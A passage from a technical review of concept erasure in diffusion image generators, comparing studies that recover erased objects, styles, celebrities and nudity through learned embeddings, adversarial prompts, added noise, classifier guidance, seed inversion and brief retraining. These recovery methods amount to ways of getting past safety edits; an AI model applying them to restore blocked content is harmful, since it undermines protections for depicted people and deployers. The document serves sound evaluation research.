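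The detector misjudged Seurat's style for another reason, because none of its 45 labels, 40 of them artists, described pointillism in general. When Shi and colleagues added the label "a pointillist painting" and rescored the same images, the rate fell from 0.94 to 0.19 for ESD-x and from 0.78 to 0.22 for UCE. The rate for the original model's Seurat images changed much less, falling from 0.88 to 0.75 in one set and staying at 0.89 in the other. The erased models had recovered a surface of coloured dots more than Seurat's way of composing a picture. In one of these cases, adding the direction only during the second half of denoising gave 0.88, while adding it only during the first half gave 0.06. The layout is mostly in place by the second half, so the timing also suggests a late change of texture.

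Other images contained cat fur without a cat, a gloved hand in Spider-Man's pose on a grey suit, and box-shaped buildings when the prompt named a truck. Van Gogh prompts sometimes produced an almost uniform orange field. A detector that chose among only five styles gave some of these images scores as high as 0.93, just under the threshold of 0.951, presumably because the other four styles fitted even less well.

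Shi and colleagues responded by using CLIP to measure how similar each altered image was to the erased model's image for the same prompt. By this measure, 31 of the 40 recovered combinations also kept the scene. The measure doesn't show whether the recovered concept is the right one, and all five Seurat cases passed.

The restored signal was the same at every image position, which may be why texture returned more easily than form. It could make the whole picture more cat-like, but it contained no information about where the head, body or legs should go. Any arrangement of these parts had to come from the erased model's layers, the rest of the prompt and the starting noise.

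### Fresh scenes, human judges and a transformer

Because many choices in the main study depended on results already seen, Shi and colleagues ran some new tests with everything fixed beforehand. For cats after UCE, they rebuilt the audit from public weights and generated 48 images per condition from six new types of scene, keeping every image even when the original model had failed to draw a cat. Separately, three people judged 20 images per condition for the same concept and method. The judges' figures count an image if at least two of them each confirmed that it showed a recognisable cat and the other things in the prompt, arranged as the prompt described.

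The last test used FLUX.1-schnell, a newer generator with a transformer in place of the U-Net. Shi and colleagues erased "English springer", a dog breed, with a closed-form method called Double Projections, and scored the images with a different detector and threshold.

| Condition | Cats after UCE, detector | Cats after UCE, human judges | English springers on FLUX, detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21 of 48 | 16 of 20 | 26 of 48 |
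| Erased model | 0 of 48 | 1 of 20 | 6 of 48 |
| Random direction added | 0 of 48 | 1 of 20 | 8 of 48 |
| Selected direction added | 7 of 48 | 10 of 20 | 11 of 48 |

On new scenes, the effect for cats was real but much smaller. The same combination succeeded in 7 of 48 cases (about 15%), compared with 76% in the main study. That is below the 20-point margin that counted as recovery in the main study. Some of the drop comes from including cases in which the original model drew no detectable cat. But even if all seven successes were among the 21 cases in which it drew one, the rate would be only a third.

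The human judgments are more favourable. Judges recognised a cat in 12 of 20 images with the selected direction and in 2 of 20 with a random one. The two sets received identical scores for the other objects and their arrangement, so the selected direction did no more harm to the rest of the scene than the random one. For this one concept and edit, the erased model often drew a whole cat, not just fur, where the prompt had placed it. The judges saw only 20 images per condition, and nobody has made the same check for the other 66 combinations.

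Shi and colleagues also used the 48 fresh cases to compare rules for choosing features, with the strength and size of the push held equal. Their own score, $A(1-R)$, gave 8 detections, specificity alone gave 1, and persistence times specificity gave none. Information about what the edit weakened therefore helped to find useful features, but SAeUron's rule gave 21 detections, as many as the original model produced on the same scenes. The features that best restore cats are apparently not the ones whose contrast the edit reduced most consistently, so the persistence score is a poor guide to where the concept went.

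The FLUX result is close to null. The erased model alone still produced detectable springers in 6 of 48 images, which leaves less room for a clean test. Adding the random direction produced two more detections, and adding the selected direction produced five more. The average detector probability rose from 0.062 to 0.107 with the random direction and to 0.142 with the selected one, so the random direction accounts for more than half of the total rise. The interval for the difference between the two directions excludes zero (0.013 to 0.066), but the estimate comes from six types of scene, which also supplied the images for choosing the direction and its strength. This pilot gives little evidence either way on whether the Stable Diffusion results carry over to transformers.

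### Where the cat came from

The audit supports two findings about erasing cats with UCE, and they probably hold for several other objects. The contrast between cats and dogs in the original model's features shrinks after erasure, and the later layers still respond when that contrast returns. This is consistent with UCE cutting off a signal while leaving the model's ability to draw cats mostly intact, as its design would lead one to expect.

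It is harder to say how much the erased model itself contributed, because both the added values and the features that carry them come from the original model. As a control in a pilot version of the audit, Shi and colleagues added the cat direction to an ESD-x model while prompting it for dogs. Cats appeared in 29 of 40 images, compared with 2 for the erased model without it and 3 with a random direction, and only 20 of the 40 images still contained the requested dog. With truck prompts, cats appeared in 5 of 40. None of these prompts contained the word "cat", so the direction alone had brought in the cat.

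The autoencoder itself can add information about the erased concept to the test. An earlier version of the audit passed the activations of a UCE-edited model through the autoencoder without adding a direction or preserving the reconstruction errors. Cats returned in 16% to 34% of images, depending on the autoencoder. The autoencoder's features were learned from activations of a model that could draw cats, and reconstructing the erased model's activations from those features apparently moved them partway back toward that model's activations. The main audit avoids this by keeping the reconstruction errors, but the direction it adds still comes from the same features.

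Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a similar audit on image classifiers in *Suppression or Deletion*. They restored autoencoder features after unlearning, and most methods failed the test. A classifier they retrained without bird images, starting from a pretrained checkpoint, also failed. Its accuracy on birds rose from 0% to between 96% and 100%, depending on the layer. Jang and colleagues attribute this to general features from pretraining, but the restored activations may also have supplied part of the answer. Either way, a successful restoration doesn't show that an unlearning method left the information behind.

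Some of the picture must still come from the erased model, because thirty feature values, repeated identically at every position, don't specify a cat sitting in a particular street. In the images that human judges accepted, the model's own layers arranged the animal and fitted it into the scene. But a model that draws dogs can already do much of this, since it can draw four legs, a head at one end and fur that follows the body. A model that had never learned cats might do nearly as well when given the same direction, and there was no such model to compare with. Shi and colleagues claim only that the erased models respond to the supplied direction, and leave open how much those models retain.

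Failed recoveries are also hard to interpret. Shi and colleagues tried to recover Van Gogh's style after ESD-x had erased it. At every step, they replaced the whole activation at the blocks chosen by the consistency rule with the original model's, but the images still did not show his style. Those blocks apparently carry too little of the style for any signal there to restore it. Yet when the team trained a new text token on 25 of the original model's Van Gogh images, the same erased model produced his style in every test image.

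## Whether an erased model can still draw the concept from other cues

An erased model may draw the concept when given one cue but not another, as Shi and colleagues' ESD-x model did with Van Gogh's style. Lu and colleagues tried several cues on the same erased models. Their paper distinguishes guidance-based avoidance from destruction-based removal, and the published version (NeurIPS 2025) covers seven erasure methods and more than 100,000 generated images.

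The researchers erased ten objects and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The objects include a church, a golf ball and a tench (a fish). For objects, accuracy is the share of images in which a ResNet-50 classifier's top prediction is the erased object, so high accuracy means that the object has come back. The unedited model scored 78.0%, which is a practical ceiling for the erased models. For styles, the researchers measured CLIP similarity.

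| Method | Name only | Learned embedding | Original model draws 5 steps | Original model draws 10 steps | Extra noise | Classifier | Classifier and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 45.6 | 75.6 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 47.8 | 73.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 33.3 | 36.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 27.7 | – | – |
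| Task vectors | 2.2 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 30.2 | 35.1 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 5.8 | 20.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.1 |

The two classifier columns come from a summary of the published paper on the website Paper Notes. The summary gives Lu and colleagues' results for every method except ESD-u.

A learned embedding is a text vector fitted to pictures of the target. It brought the object back in most images for UCE, ESD-x and RECE, in about a third for ESD-u, and in very few for the other three. An automated search for adversarial prompts, which is limited to ordinary tokens, was much less successful. Its success rates were 26.8% for UCE, 21.0% for ESD-x, 16.6% for ESD-u and 7.2% for RECE. Both methods search for an input that makes the model draw the target, while the other tests give the model a partial picture or interfere with the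 sampling.

### Finishing a picture that the original model began

In the diffusion completion test, the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps. The erased model then completes the remaining steps from the unfinished latent.

After so few steps the latent still looks like noise, which makes up about 98% of its variance after 5 steps and about 96% after 10 with Stable Diffusion's standard noise schedule. The small remaining signal matters because the early steps settle the rough layout. A church at this stage might be a tall pale shape against a darker background, which the erased model has to turn into walls, windows and a roof.

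The UCE-edited model finished the church in 42.7% of images after 5 steps and 62.1% after 10. Lu and colleagues used the empty prompt as UCE's anchor, so the word "church" added little or nothing to these later steps. The unchanged layers finished the building mostly from what was already in the latent.

The starting latent alone didn't determine the result. Models erased with gradient ascent completed a recognisable object in only 3.2% of cases after 10 steps, and those erased with task vectors did so in 6.1%. So when a UCE-edited model completes a garbage truck, its layers are contributing something that these other models lack or suppress.

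Another five steps from the original model raised STEREO's average accuracy from 3.2% to 21.2%, but ESD-u's only from 32.5% to 36.9%. If ESD-u's edited layers had only lost the ability to start drawing a church, the extra steps should have helped more. The edited layers may keep pushing the image away from the target during the later steps. Alternatively, the edit may have left some of the ten objects almost untouched and removed others completely, so that extra steps could change little in either group. The average accuracy doesn't distinguish these explanations, but results for individual objects might.

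The test would be more informative if the erased model also completed the same latent under an empty prompt, because its response to the concept's name could then no longer steer the picture away from the concept. If a gradient-ascent model still drew no church, that would be stronger evidence that it can't draw one.

### A picture with a hole in it

In the inpainting test, Lu and colleagues generate a picture of the target with the original model, cover its centre with a white box, and have the erased model fill the gap. The box is 225 by 225 pixels in a 512 by 512 image, so it hides only 19% of the picture.

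| Model | Whole-image accuracy (%) | CLIP score inside the hole |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.7 | 29.5 |
| UCE | 69.1 | 26.9 |
| ESD-x | 69.1 | 26.8 |
| RECE | 68.2 | 26.3 |
| Task vectors | 66.8 | 25.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 61.7 | 24.8 |
| ESD-u | 68.5 | 23.9 |
| STEREO | 63.8 | 22.7 |

Whole-image accuracy is of very little use here because the original model drew 81% of the pixels, and a church with a blurred middle still has a steeple at the top and walls at the sides. That is why the gradient-ascent model scores 61.7% on this test, although it never got above 7% on any of the others. The accuracies of all seven edited models are within eight points of each other. Calibrating them would require the classifier's accuracy on the same pictures with the white box left in place.

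The CLIP score inside the hole measures how well the filled area alone matches the concept's name, so the surroundings can't raise it directly. The range of scores is wider relative to what a model without the concept could achieve. When a prompt only named the target, the erased models' images had average CLIP scores between 19.6 and 24.3, though almost none contained the object. The filled areas from STEREO, ESD-u and gradient ascent score about the same as those images or slightly higher. UCE and ESD-x are roughly halfway between that level and the original model's 29.5. The comparison is approximate because one score covers a patch and the other a full image, and the standard deviations are about 2 to 5 points.

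ESD-u changes position most between the two measures. It is almost level with UCE on whole-image accuracy but scores below gradient ascent inside the hole. *Where Do Erased Concepts Go in Diffusion Models?*, an earlier workshop paper by Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, reported that destruction-based methods did significantly worse at inpainting than guidance-based ones, and classed ESD-u as guidance-based. The later scores inside the hole don't fit this division, since ESD-u is near the bottom and task vectors are close to RECE.

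Filling in a masked box well is only modest evidence that the model retains the concept, because any competent image generator can continue the edge of a roof or the stripes of a parachute across a gap. The test is harder if the box hides the part that identifies the object, such as a dog's whole head.

### Extra noise during sampling

Most erasure tests use a deterministic sampler, which always turns the same starting noise into the same image. Lu and colleagues added fresh random noise after each denoising step instead. Their workshop paper writes the step as

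$$\tilde x_{t-1} = (\tilde x_t - \alpha\,\epsilon_D) + \eta\,\epsilon,$$

where $\alpha\,\epsilon_D$ is the noise that the sampler removes, $\epsilon$ is new random noise and $\eta$ sets its strength. The test needs no training and no search for a special prompt. The user types "church" as before, and only the sampling procedure changes.

An edit may steer the usual path away from churches without removing them from the images the model can reach. Extra noise could push the latent off that path and into a region where the remaining layers guide it back to a church. The erased concept appeared in 30.7% of images for ESD-x, 27.7% for ESD-u and 21.9% for UCE, but in only 2.7% for gradient ascent and 1.1% for STEREO. Lu and colleagues also show cases where extra noise brought back "church" but the learned embedding and the adversarial prompts both failed.

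They support the test with a proof sketch, which assumes that some partly denoised latents still evoke a weak trace of the concept in the erased model. Since random noise can carry the latent almost anywhere, they conclude that the probability of generating the concept is above zero. But whether any trace survives is the point in dispute. The conclusion also sets no minimum probability, so it would hold even if the concept appeared only once in a billion images.

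The measured rates also depend on how many attempts each prompt received. Lu and colleagues tried six noise strengths from 1.0 to 1.85, each with four small rescalings, and used CLIP to choose the best of the resulting 24 images. If every image independently had a 1% chance of showing the object, 21% of prompts would produce it at least once in 24 attempts. The ESD-u model ordinarily drew the named object in 1.0% of images, so 24 attempts could account for most of its measured 27.7%. The same calculation gives 66% for UCE, far above the observed 21.9%, presumably because the ordinary successes come from a few prompts on which the edit worked badly.

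Standard samplers that add the usual amount of noise already gave fairly high rates:

| Sampler | ESD-u | ESD-x | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM with ordinary noise | 13.8 | 20.6 | 18.3 |
| DDPM | 13.0 | 20.4 | 16.9 |
| Extra noise, best of 24 | 27.7 | 30.7 | 21.9 |

Adding more than the ordinary amount of noise gained only a few points for UCE. How much the randomness itself helps depends on whether the standard samplers also had 24 attempts. If they had one attempt each, switching from a deterministic sampler to a random one is enough to bring back an erased object in more than a tenth of images, which would matter to anyone who tests an edit with a single sampler. The cleanest control would be to generate 24 deterministic images from different starting noises and have CLIP choose the best again.

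### Steering with a classifier

For the classifier test, Lu and colleagues trained a small network on latents to estimate, at any denoising step, the probability that the latent is turning into the target. During generation they compute how each number in the latent would have to change to raise that probability, and move the latent a little in that direction. With $\ell$ for the classifier's loss on the answer "yes, this is the target", the added step is

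$$-\,s\,\sigma_t\,\nabla_{x_t}\ell,$$

where $s$ sets the strength and $\sigma_t$ scales the step to the current noise level. The erased model's weights and the prompt stay as they were.

The classifier supplies more information about the target than random noise does, because its training examples included the target. At every step, its gradient steers the image toward looking more like a French horn. However, the same procedure reached 45.6% for UCE and 47.8% for ESD-x but only 3.7% for gradient ascent, so the classifier's gradient produces an object only when the generator can build on it.

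After erasure with task vectors, learned embeddings recovered the object in 6.2% of images and diffusion completion in at most 6.1%, but classifier guidance recovered it in 30.2%. Someone who ran only the earlier tests would have concluded that the objects were nearly gone.

Classifier guidance with extra noise brought UCE to 75.6% and ESD-x to 73.3%, close to the unedited model's 78.0%. STEREO, which had resisted most of the other tests, reached 20.3%. According to the Paper Notes summary, Lu and colleagues searched 24 guidance strengths, so these rates too come from many attempts per prompt. UCE's recovery is too large for that to matter much, but STEREO's and RECE's figures are harder to interpret without knowing how the rate grows with the number of attempts.

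### The cost to other concepts

Models that resist recovery also tend to draw other concepts worse. For every erased concept, Lu and colleagues generated ten images of each of the twelve others and measured how often the classifier recognised them. The last column below gives each method's highest recovery rate across all tests except inpainting and, for ESD-u, the two classifier tests.

| Method | Accuracy on unrelated concepts (%) | Highest recovery of the target (%) |
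|---|---|---|
| UCE | 75.0 | 75.6 |
| RECE | 71.7 | 58.2 |
| ESD-x | 71.3 | 73.3 |
| ESD-u | 70.4 | 36.9 |
| Task vectors | 60.4 | 35.1 |
| STEREO | 52.8 | 21.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 52.2 | 6.5 |

The ten objects serve as each other's controls, so the unedited model's 78.0% is a fair reference point. Compared with that, UCE scores about three points lower on unrelated objects, and gradient ascent scores about 26 points lower. Lu and colleagues describe this loss as a trade-off for robustness.

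General damage could explain part of the resistance, because a model that draws golf balls badly will also draw churches badly when something pushes it toward them. Gradient ascent left accuracy on unrelated objects at about two-thirds of the original level. If it had damaged churches and the other targets only to the same degree, a learned embedding should have recovered them about two-thirds as often as it did for UCE, or in about 48% of images. It recovered them in only 0.6%, so gradient ascent affected the targets far more than it affected other objects.

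In the middle of the table, the trade-off between erasing a concept and preserving others is weak. ESD-x and ESD-u preserve unrelated objects almost equally well, yet the learned embedding recovered the target twice as often from ESD-x. Adversarial prompts succeeded about a quarter as often against RECE as against UCE, while RECE scored three points lower on preservation. The controls are also fairly easy to preserve, since a golf ball has little in common with a church. Wang and colleagues found that RECE damaged closely related concepts far more than UCE did.

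The results also depend on when the developer stops training. Lu and colleagues ran gradient ascent with cautious settings, for 60 training steps on most concepts and only 10 on English springers and garbage trucks, because longer training degrades the whole model. A different stopping point would move the method along the trade-off, so the table compares particular settings as much as methods.

*Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2025) reports a similar pattern for sexual content, with some exceptions. The original model produced the unwanted content in 64.7% of images, UCE in 60.4% and ESD in 34.4%. On "pinpoint-ness", a score for how precisely a method hits its target, the original model scored 0.589, UCE 0.550 and ESD only 0.127. Ablating Concepts reduced the content to 43.9% of images and still scored 0.467. Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers sampling instead of changing the weights, matched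 ESD's removal at 34.0% and scored 0.527. A large drop in unwanted images can therefore come without heavy collateral damage, but Safe Latent Diffusion achieves this without erasing anything from the model.

### What this implies for the layers behind cross-attention

UCE and RECE edit only the key and value matrices of cross-attention, so every other layer is identical in the two models. Classifier guidance with extra noise recovered the object in 75.6% of images for UCE and 36.7% for RECE. The gap must therefore come from RECE's edited matrices responding to the prompt in a way that hinders recovery, for example by adding a signal that steers the image away from the object at every step.

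A low recovery rate is therefore poor evidence of removal. We know that RECE's edit destroyed nothing in these layers, but if a method that edits the whole network had produced the same figures, we would naturally have inferred that it had destroyed about half of what the layers held.

High recovery rates for UCE and ESD-x mostly follow from their design, which leaves other layers intact. They also show that these layers will produce the object from a partly denoised latent or under external guidance, even when the original keys and values are not restored.

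The tests give new information about ESD-u because it edits the layers that draw the picture. These layers still produced the target in roughly a third of images from a learned embedding or a half-finished latent, so they must still be able to draw at least some of the ten objects. Shi and colleagues restored internal signals instead, and also recovered some concepts from ESD-u but not others. The weak fill inside the hole and the small gain from extra completion steps suggest that the edit either damaged these layers or left them pushing away from the target, though RECE's results are a reason not to assume damage.

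How thoroughly task vectors and STEREO seem to erase a concept depends on the cue. For task vectors, the 30.2% under classifier guidance is decent evidence that the model with shifted weights can still draw many of the objects with help. STEREO's 21.2% after ten steps from the original model supports a weaker version of the same claim.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their division between avoidance and destruction isn't absolute, and that task vectors and STEREO behave differently under different tests. They also assign these categories based on behaviour and don't measure how likely the model is to generate the concept.

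Lu and colleagues also examine what a model draws instead of the target. They generated 25 images per concept at increasing strengths of each edit and tracked the average CLIP embedding. Models edited with gradient ascent or task vectors drifted steadily toward one consistent substitute, which the workshop paper calls a "memory sink", while ESD gave varied pictures. Using a learned embedding, they found that the original model could already draw these substitutes. But redirecting a concept to an anchor should also produce a consistent substitute. A model edited with UCE to send "cat" to "dog" will draw a dog every time, with its layers fully intact, and Lu and colleagues concede that avoidance can look like destruction on this test.

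Of the seven methods, only gradient ascent resisted every cue except the nearly complete picture, so it is the best candidate for producing a model whose layers can no longer draw the target. But reversing the loss on 500 pictures of churches teaches the model to predict the wrong noise for a partly denoised church. To do this selectively, leaving golf balls recognisable half the time, the layers may still have to respond to churches differently from other things. Training a new probe on noised photographs would test this, because the probe measures the layers' response without the model having to draw.

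## Telling retained knowledge from information supplied by the test

Any test that brings an erased concept back gives the model something extra that may itself contain the concept, such as a fitted text vector, feature values recorded from the original model, or the half-finished images that Lu and colleagues used. Shi and colleagues used random directions as a control, which shows that the particular direction matters but not how much of the concept the erased model had retained. A better check, as with linear probes, is to run the same test on a network that holds no information about the concept.

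*TINA+* reports this check for tests that search for a suitable starting noise. The control, a U-Net with random weights, gave results that undermined the same researchers' earlier findings.

### Starting noise that reproduces a picture

Inversion runs a deterministic sampler backwards to estimate the starting noise, or seed, that leads to a given picture. Inversion is useful for studying erasure because the prompt can stay empty. If a church-erased model turns some seed into a church with an empty prompt, the redirected text signal did not contribute to the image.

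In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) tested six concepts in models edited with nine erasure methods. They inverted pictures of each concept, using the captions as prompts, to find seeds from which the edited models could regenerate the pictures. The regenerated pictures closely matched the originals. They then measured how far the likelihoods of each concept's seeds lay from those of random noise, and divided this by the same distance for everyday photographs. A ratio near 1 means that the erased concept is about as reachable as the content of everyday photographs. The highest ratio was 2.49, for parachutes after ESD, and many edited models scored about the same as the unedited one. They conclude that the edited models still retain the concepts.

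This likelihood measure can't show whether a seed encodes a picture, because sampling draws its noise from a normal distribution in which a seed's likelihood depends only on its length. The ratio could also stay near 1 if an inversion error shortened every seed, because the church seeds and the everyday seeds would move away from ordinary noise together.

The conference version of *TINA+* introduced TINA, a method that uses an empty prompt and a more accurate inversion. TINA recovered Van Gogh's style from models edited with eight methods, at rates from 44% for STEREO to 80% for SPM. The paper calls a successful reconstruction "definitive proof that the visual knowledge persists".

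A seed that reproduces a picture of an erased concept may not show that the model retained the concept, because the seed can hold the whole picture. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the seed contains 16,384 numbers, exactly as many as the latent of the finished picture. Suppose a network always predicted zero noise. Each sampling step would then only rescale the latent, so the seed for any picture would be that picture's latent at roughly 7% of its original strength, and sampling would scale it back up. The network would reproduce every picture perfectly without having learned anything about them.

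### The random network

A real network with random weights isn't quite that simple, but it behaved similarly. The researchers gave it 50 pictures in Van Gogh's style and 50 of Taylor Swift, all generated by the original model, and counted how often a detector recognised the style or the person in the reconstructions. The table compares these rates with the averages for erased models.

| Network and target | Standard inversion (%) | TINA (%) | TINA+ (%) |
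|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, Van Gogh | 48 | 60 | 0 |
| Random weights, Taylor Swift | 86 | 88 | 0 |
| Eight erased models, Van Gogh | – | 69.5 | 66.8 |
| Five erased models, tench | – | 72.0 | 72.0 |

A detector recognised Taylor Swift in most of the pictures generated by a network that had never processed an image of a person. TINA's more accurate inversion made the problem slightly worse, presumably because it fitted a seed to each picture more closely.

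As in the zero-noise example, the latents on the random network shrank when they should have grown toward the size of pure noise. TINA+ therefore penalises a latent whose squared length falls more than ten standard deviations below the expected value. It also starts the inversion from a slightly noised copy of the picture, because the first few steps are numerically fragile. With only the second change, false recoveries were still 28% for Van Gogh and 60% for Taylor Swift, so most of the reduction came from the penalty.

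The random-weights control invalidates the strong claim in the conference version of *TINA+*. TINA scored 44% for Van Gogh after STEREO, lower than the 60% it scored on random weights, so the result is no evidence that the STEREO model retained anything. The other seven methods' rates of 70% to 80% are above the control, but not by much. Results from standard inversion have the same problem. Nobody seems to have run the control on the inversion method that Rusanovsky and colleagues used, so their high-quality reconstructions might come partly from the seeds.

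The correction removed every false recovery on the random network, but on erased models it lowered the average for Van Gogh by less than three points and left the average for tench unchanged. If TINA's successes on erased models had come from the same shrinking latents, most of them should have disappeared too. So the reconstructions from erased models depend on something those models learned in training.

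The random-network test was fairly small, covering only one style and one person. With no successes in 50 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 7%. The researchers also designed the penalty after seeing how inversion failed on random weights, so the zeros show that they fixed a known fault. A different network without the concept might expose another one.

### What the erased models had learned

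TINA+ recovered concepts from nearly every model. Its average recovery rates, taken over eight erasure methods for each concept, were 91.7% for nudity, 89.5% for churches, 88.5% for parachutes, 79.3% for garbage trucks and 75.0% for tench. After STEREO erased three celebrities, five prompt-based attacks recovered none of them, but TINA+ recovered Taylor Swift in 94% of cases, Adam Lambert in 64% and Elon Musk in 46%.

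The researchers take this as evidence that erasure leaves the visual knowledge of the concept in place. But a random network is too lenient a comparison to establish this, as it was for probes. A model trained on everything except churches would still have learned about edges, surfaces and lighting, and it might rebuild a church from a well-chosen seed because a church is a natural-looking building.

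The rates also vary little between erasure methods. For churches, they range from 78% to 94%, whereas those of the strongest prompt-based attack range from 4% to 98% on the same eight models. Perhaps all eight methods leave the visual knowledge almost untouched and differ only in how they block the text, but a test that could rebuild almost any natural picture would also give high and similar rates for every method.

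Rusanovsky and colleagues came closest to testing whether a reconstruction depends on knowledge the model retains or on information supplied by the test. They cut a picture of a church into small patches, shuffled them, and inverted the result in a church-erased model. The reconstruction was poor, at 15 decibels compared with about 25 or more for their other reconstructions, and its seed was less likely than that of the intact church. Inversion therefore depends on how natural the picture is. But this was a single example, and a shuffled picture is unlike any of the model's training images. The result shows that the model's training on images in general matters, but not whether its training on churches does.

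A more useful control would be a natural picture of something the model can't know. For celebrities, one could invert photographs of private individuals in the same STEREO model and check whether a face-matching system recognises them in the reconstructions. If it recognised them about as often as TINA+ recovered Taylor Swift, the 94% figure would measure how well the model rebuilds faces and would not be evidence that it had retained hers.

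### Clusters in the middle block

*TINA+* also looks at the activations that the optimised seeds produce. The researchers erased tench, church, parachute and garbage truck with ESD, found 50 seeds for each, and ran the corresponding erased U-Net on each seed with an empty prompt. They averaged the output of the middle block's last convolutional unit over image positions and plotted the results with t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together in two dimensions. The seeds showed little grouping by concept, but the activations formed four separate clusters.

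The conference version of *TINA+* presents the same pattern as confirming that the forbidden knowledge persists, while the later paper says only that the pattern is consistent with residual representations of the concepts. The weaker wording is appropriate, but even it may claim too much, because each concept had its own erased model. ESD changes the weights differently for each concept, so each model may shift the activations for any input in a different direction. The map could then show four clusters even if every model had received the same 50 seeds. Running all 200 seeds through a single model would remove this problem.

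The other likely source is the seeds. The researchers fitted each one to a picture of the concept, so it already contained information about the picture, though t-SNE couldn't pick that out among 16,384 numbers. The middle block responds to whatever structure is emerging from the noise. Parachute pictures tend to be mostly sky and garbage truck pictures mostly street, so a network could separate the two without having learned what either object is. The random network is the natural control for this kind of leak, but the researchers used it in the reconstruction tests and not in the clustering.

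A harder clustering test could show something about retention by checking whether seeds for churches and seeds for other large buildings separate in the church-erased model. Running the same seeds through a model that had never learned churches would show how much separation to expect from general knowledge of buildings. Without that comparison, the clusters show only that the seeds lead to different internal responses, which is already clear from the different pictures they produce.

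### Relearning an erased concept

Another way to look for retained knowledge is to briefly retrain the erased model and see whether the concept returns. If it comes back after a few minutes of training, it seems unlikely to have disappeared.

In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) retrained Stable Diffusion 1.4 in two ways after ESD and UCE had erased ten objects and five painters' styles. The first was about 200 steps of ESD's own objective with the sign of the guidance reversed to strengthen the concept. The second was 500 steps of DreamBooth, which personalises an image generator by training it on a few pictures of a subject. The table gives the average share of images in which a classifier recognised the erased object.

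| Erasure method | Original model (%) | After erasure (%) | After reversed ESD (%) | After DreamBooth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9 | 0.5 | 76.7 | 47.0 |
| UCE | 74.9 | 11.2 | 48.8 | 58.3 |

Each run took less than seven minutes on one graphics card. Liu and Zhang conclude that both erasure methods suppress concepts without removing them.

DreamBooth is designed to teach a model things it has never seen. After training on a handful of photographs of someone's dog, the model will draw that dog. So when DreamBooth brings back an erased chain saw, the chain saw may have come from the training pictures rather than from knowledge the model retained.

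Some of the scores are hard to explain as recovery. After ESD had erased Caravaggio's style, DreamBooth raised the CLIP similarity between the images and the style's description from 0.099 to 0.971, while the original model scored 0.226. A model can't recover more of a style than it had, so the surplus must come from the DreamBooth training or from the measurement. CLIP similarities between an image and a text rarely exceed about 0.4, which makes comparisons across these columns doubtful. For golf balls, which UCE had hardly erased, DreamBooth lowered the score from 68.5% to 15.0%.

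The reversed ESD objective looks like a fairer test because its formula needs no photographs. It trains the model to predict

$$\epsilon(x_t,c^*,t) + \gamma\,[\epsilon(x_t,c,t) - \epsilon(x_t,\varnothing,t)],$$

where $c$ is the erased concept, such as "a photo of a church", $c^*$ is a broader one, such as "a photo of a building", and $\gamma$ sets the strength. The test's value depends on which model makes these three predictions. If the erased model makes them, the training only amplifies what that model already does with the word "church". If the original model makes them, then the original model is teaching the erased one to draw churches again.

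The paper doesn't make clear whether the original model supplied the target. Liu and Zhang write the formula with the symbol for the original model's weights, but describe the method as using signals within the erased models. The results suggest that the original model was involved. A model that ESD has edited successfully responds to "church" by moving away from churches, so amplifying its own response should push it further away. Yet accuracy returned to 76.7%, slightly above the original model's. After UCE, recognition of the French horn rose from 2.5% to 99.3%, which would be surprising if the only signal were the small response UCE had left. If the original model supplied the target, these figures show that an erased model can learn from an intact one, but are weak evidence of what it retained.

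### How fast is fast?

Relearning could still be good evidence if researchers compared its speed with that of learning something new. Suppose an erased model needs 40 training steps before half its images show a church, and 400 steps to learn an equally complicated kind of building it has never seen. The difference would be evidence that the weights still held something useful about churches. If both took about 40 steps, the quick return of the church would show only that the model learns buildings quickly. Liu and Zhang make no such comparison.

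The new concept has to be about as hard to learn as the erased one. For an erased car model, one could use a car that appeared after the training data was collected, and for a celebrity, a private individual with a similar number of photographs. Finding a new concept comparable to objects like churches and parachutes is harder, because training data from the web includes almost every common object.

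In *Memory Self-Regeneration*, Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025) partly compare erasure methods by giving the erased models the same kind of retraining. They trained a small add-on on a few images of the erased concept and variations of those images. The figures below show the share of risky prompts that produced nudity, with the original model at 100%.

| Erasure method | Before retraining (%) | After retraining (%) |
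|---|---|---|
| ESD | 20.4 | 68.3 |
| SPM | 54.9 | 81.0 |
| AdvUnlearn | 7.7 | 24.7 |
| MACE | 9.2 | 24.7 |
| UCE | 21.8 | 36.6 |
| SalUn | 1.4 | 9.2 |
| Scissorhands | 0.0 | 0.0 |

SalUn and Scissorhands are fine-tuning methods that choose which weights to change by their importance to the concept. Because the retraining was similar throughout, the large differences must come mostly from the erased models. Polowczyk and colleagues distinguish short-term forgetting, where a concept returns quickly, from long-term forgetting, where it returns slowly or not at all. They suggest that short-term forgetting only hides the concept, while long-term forgetting changes the underlying representations.

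UCE is a problem for this interpretation because it gained only 15 points, compared with 48 for ESD, even though it leaves every layer that draws the picture unchanged. A slow return can therefore mean that the edit blocks the text signal in a way that is hard to undo. Scissorhands poses a different problem, because its images were far less realistic than the original model's even before retraining (129 compared with 17 on a measure where lower is better). A model in that state might fail to learn any new concept from a few images.

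Relearning and inversion also give different results. After SalUn was used to erase nudity, relearning brought the rate to only 9.2%, whereas inversion with TINA+ recovered the content in 73.7% of cases. The two studies may have used different SalUn models, but a gap this large suggests that the tests measure different things. An inverted seed already contains a particular picture, while a retrained model has to produce new pictures from new prompts.

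### A model that never saw the concept

For inversion and relearning, as for probes, the strongest baseline is a model with the same architecture, trained on the same data with the concept removed. A test's results would be evidence of retention only to the extent that it recovers more from the erased model than from this baseline.

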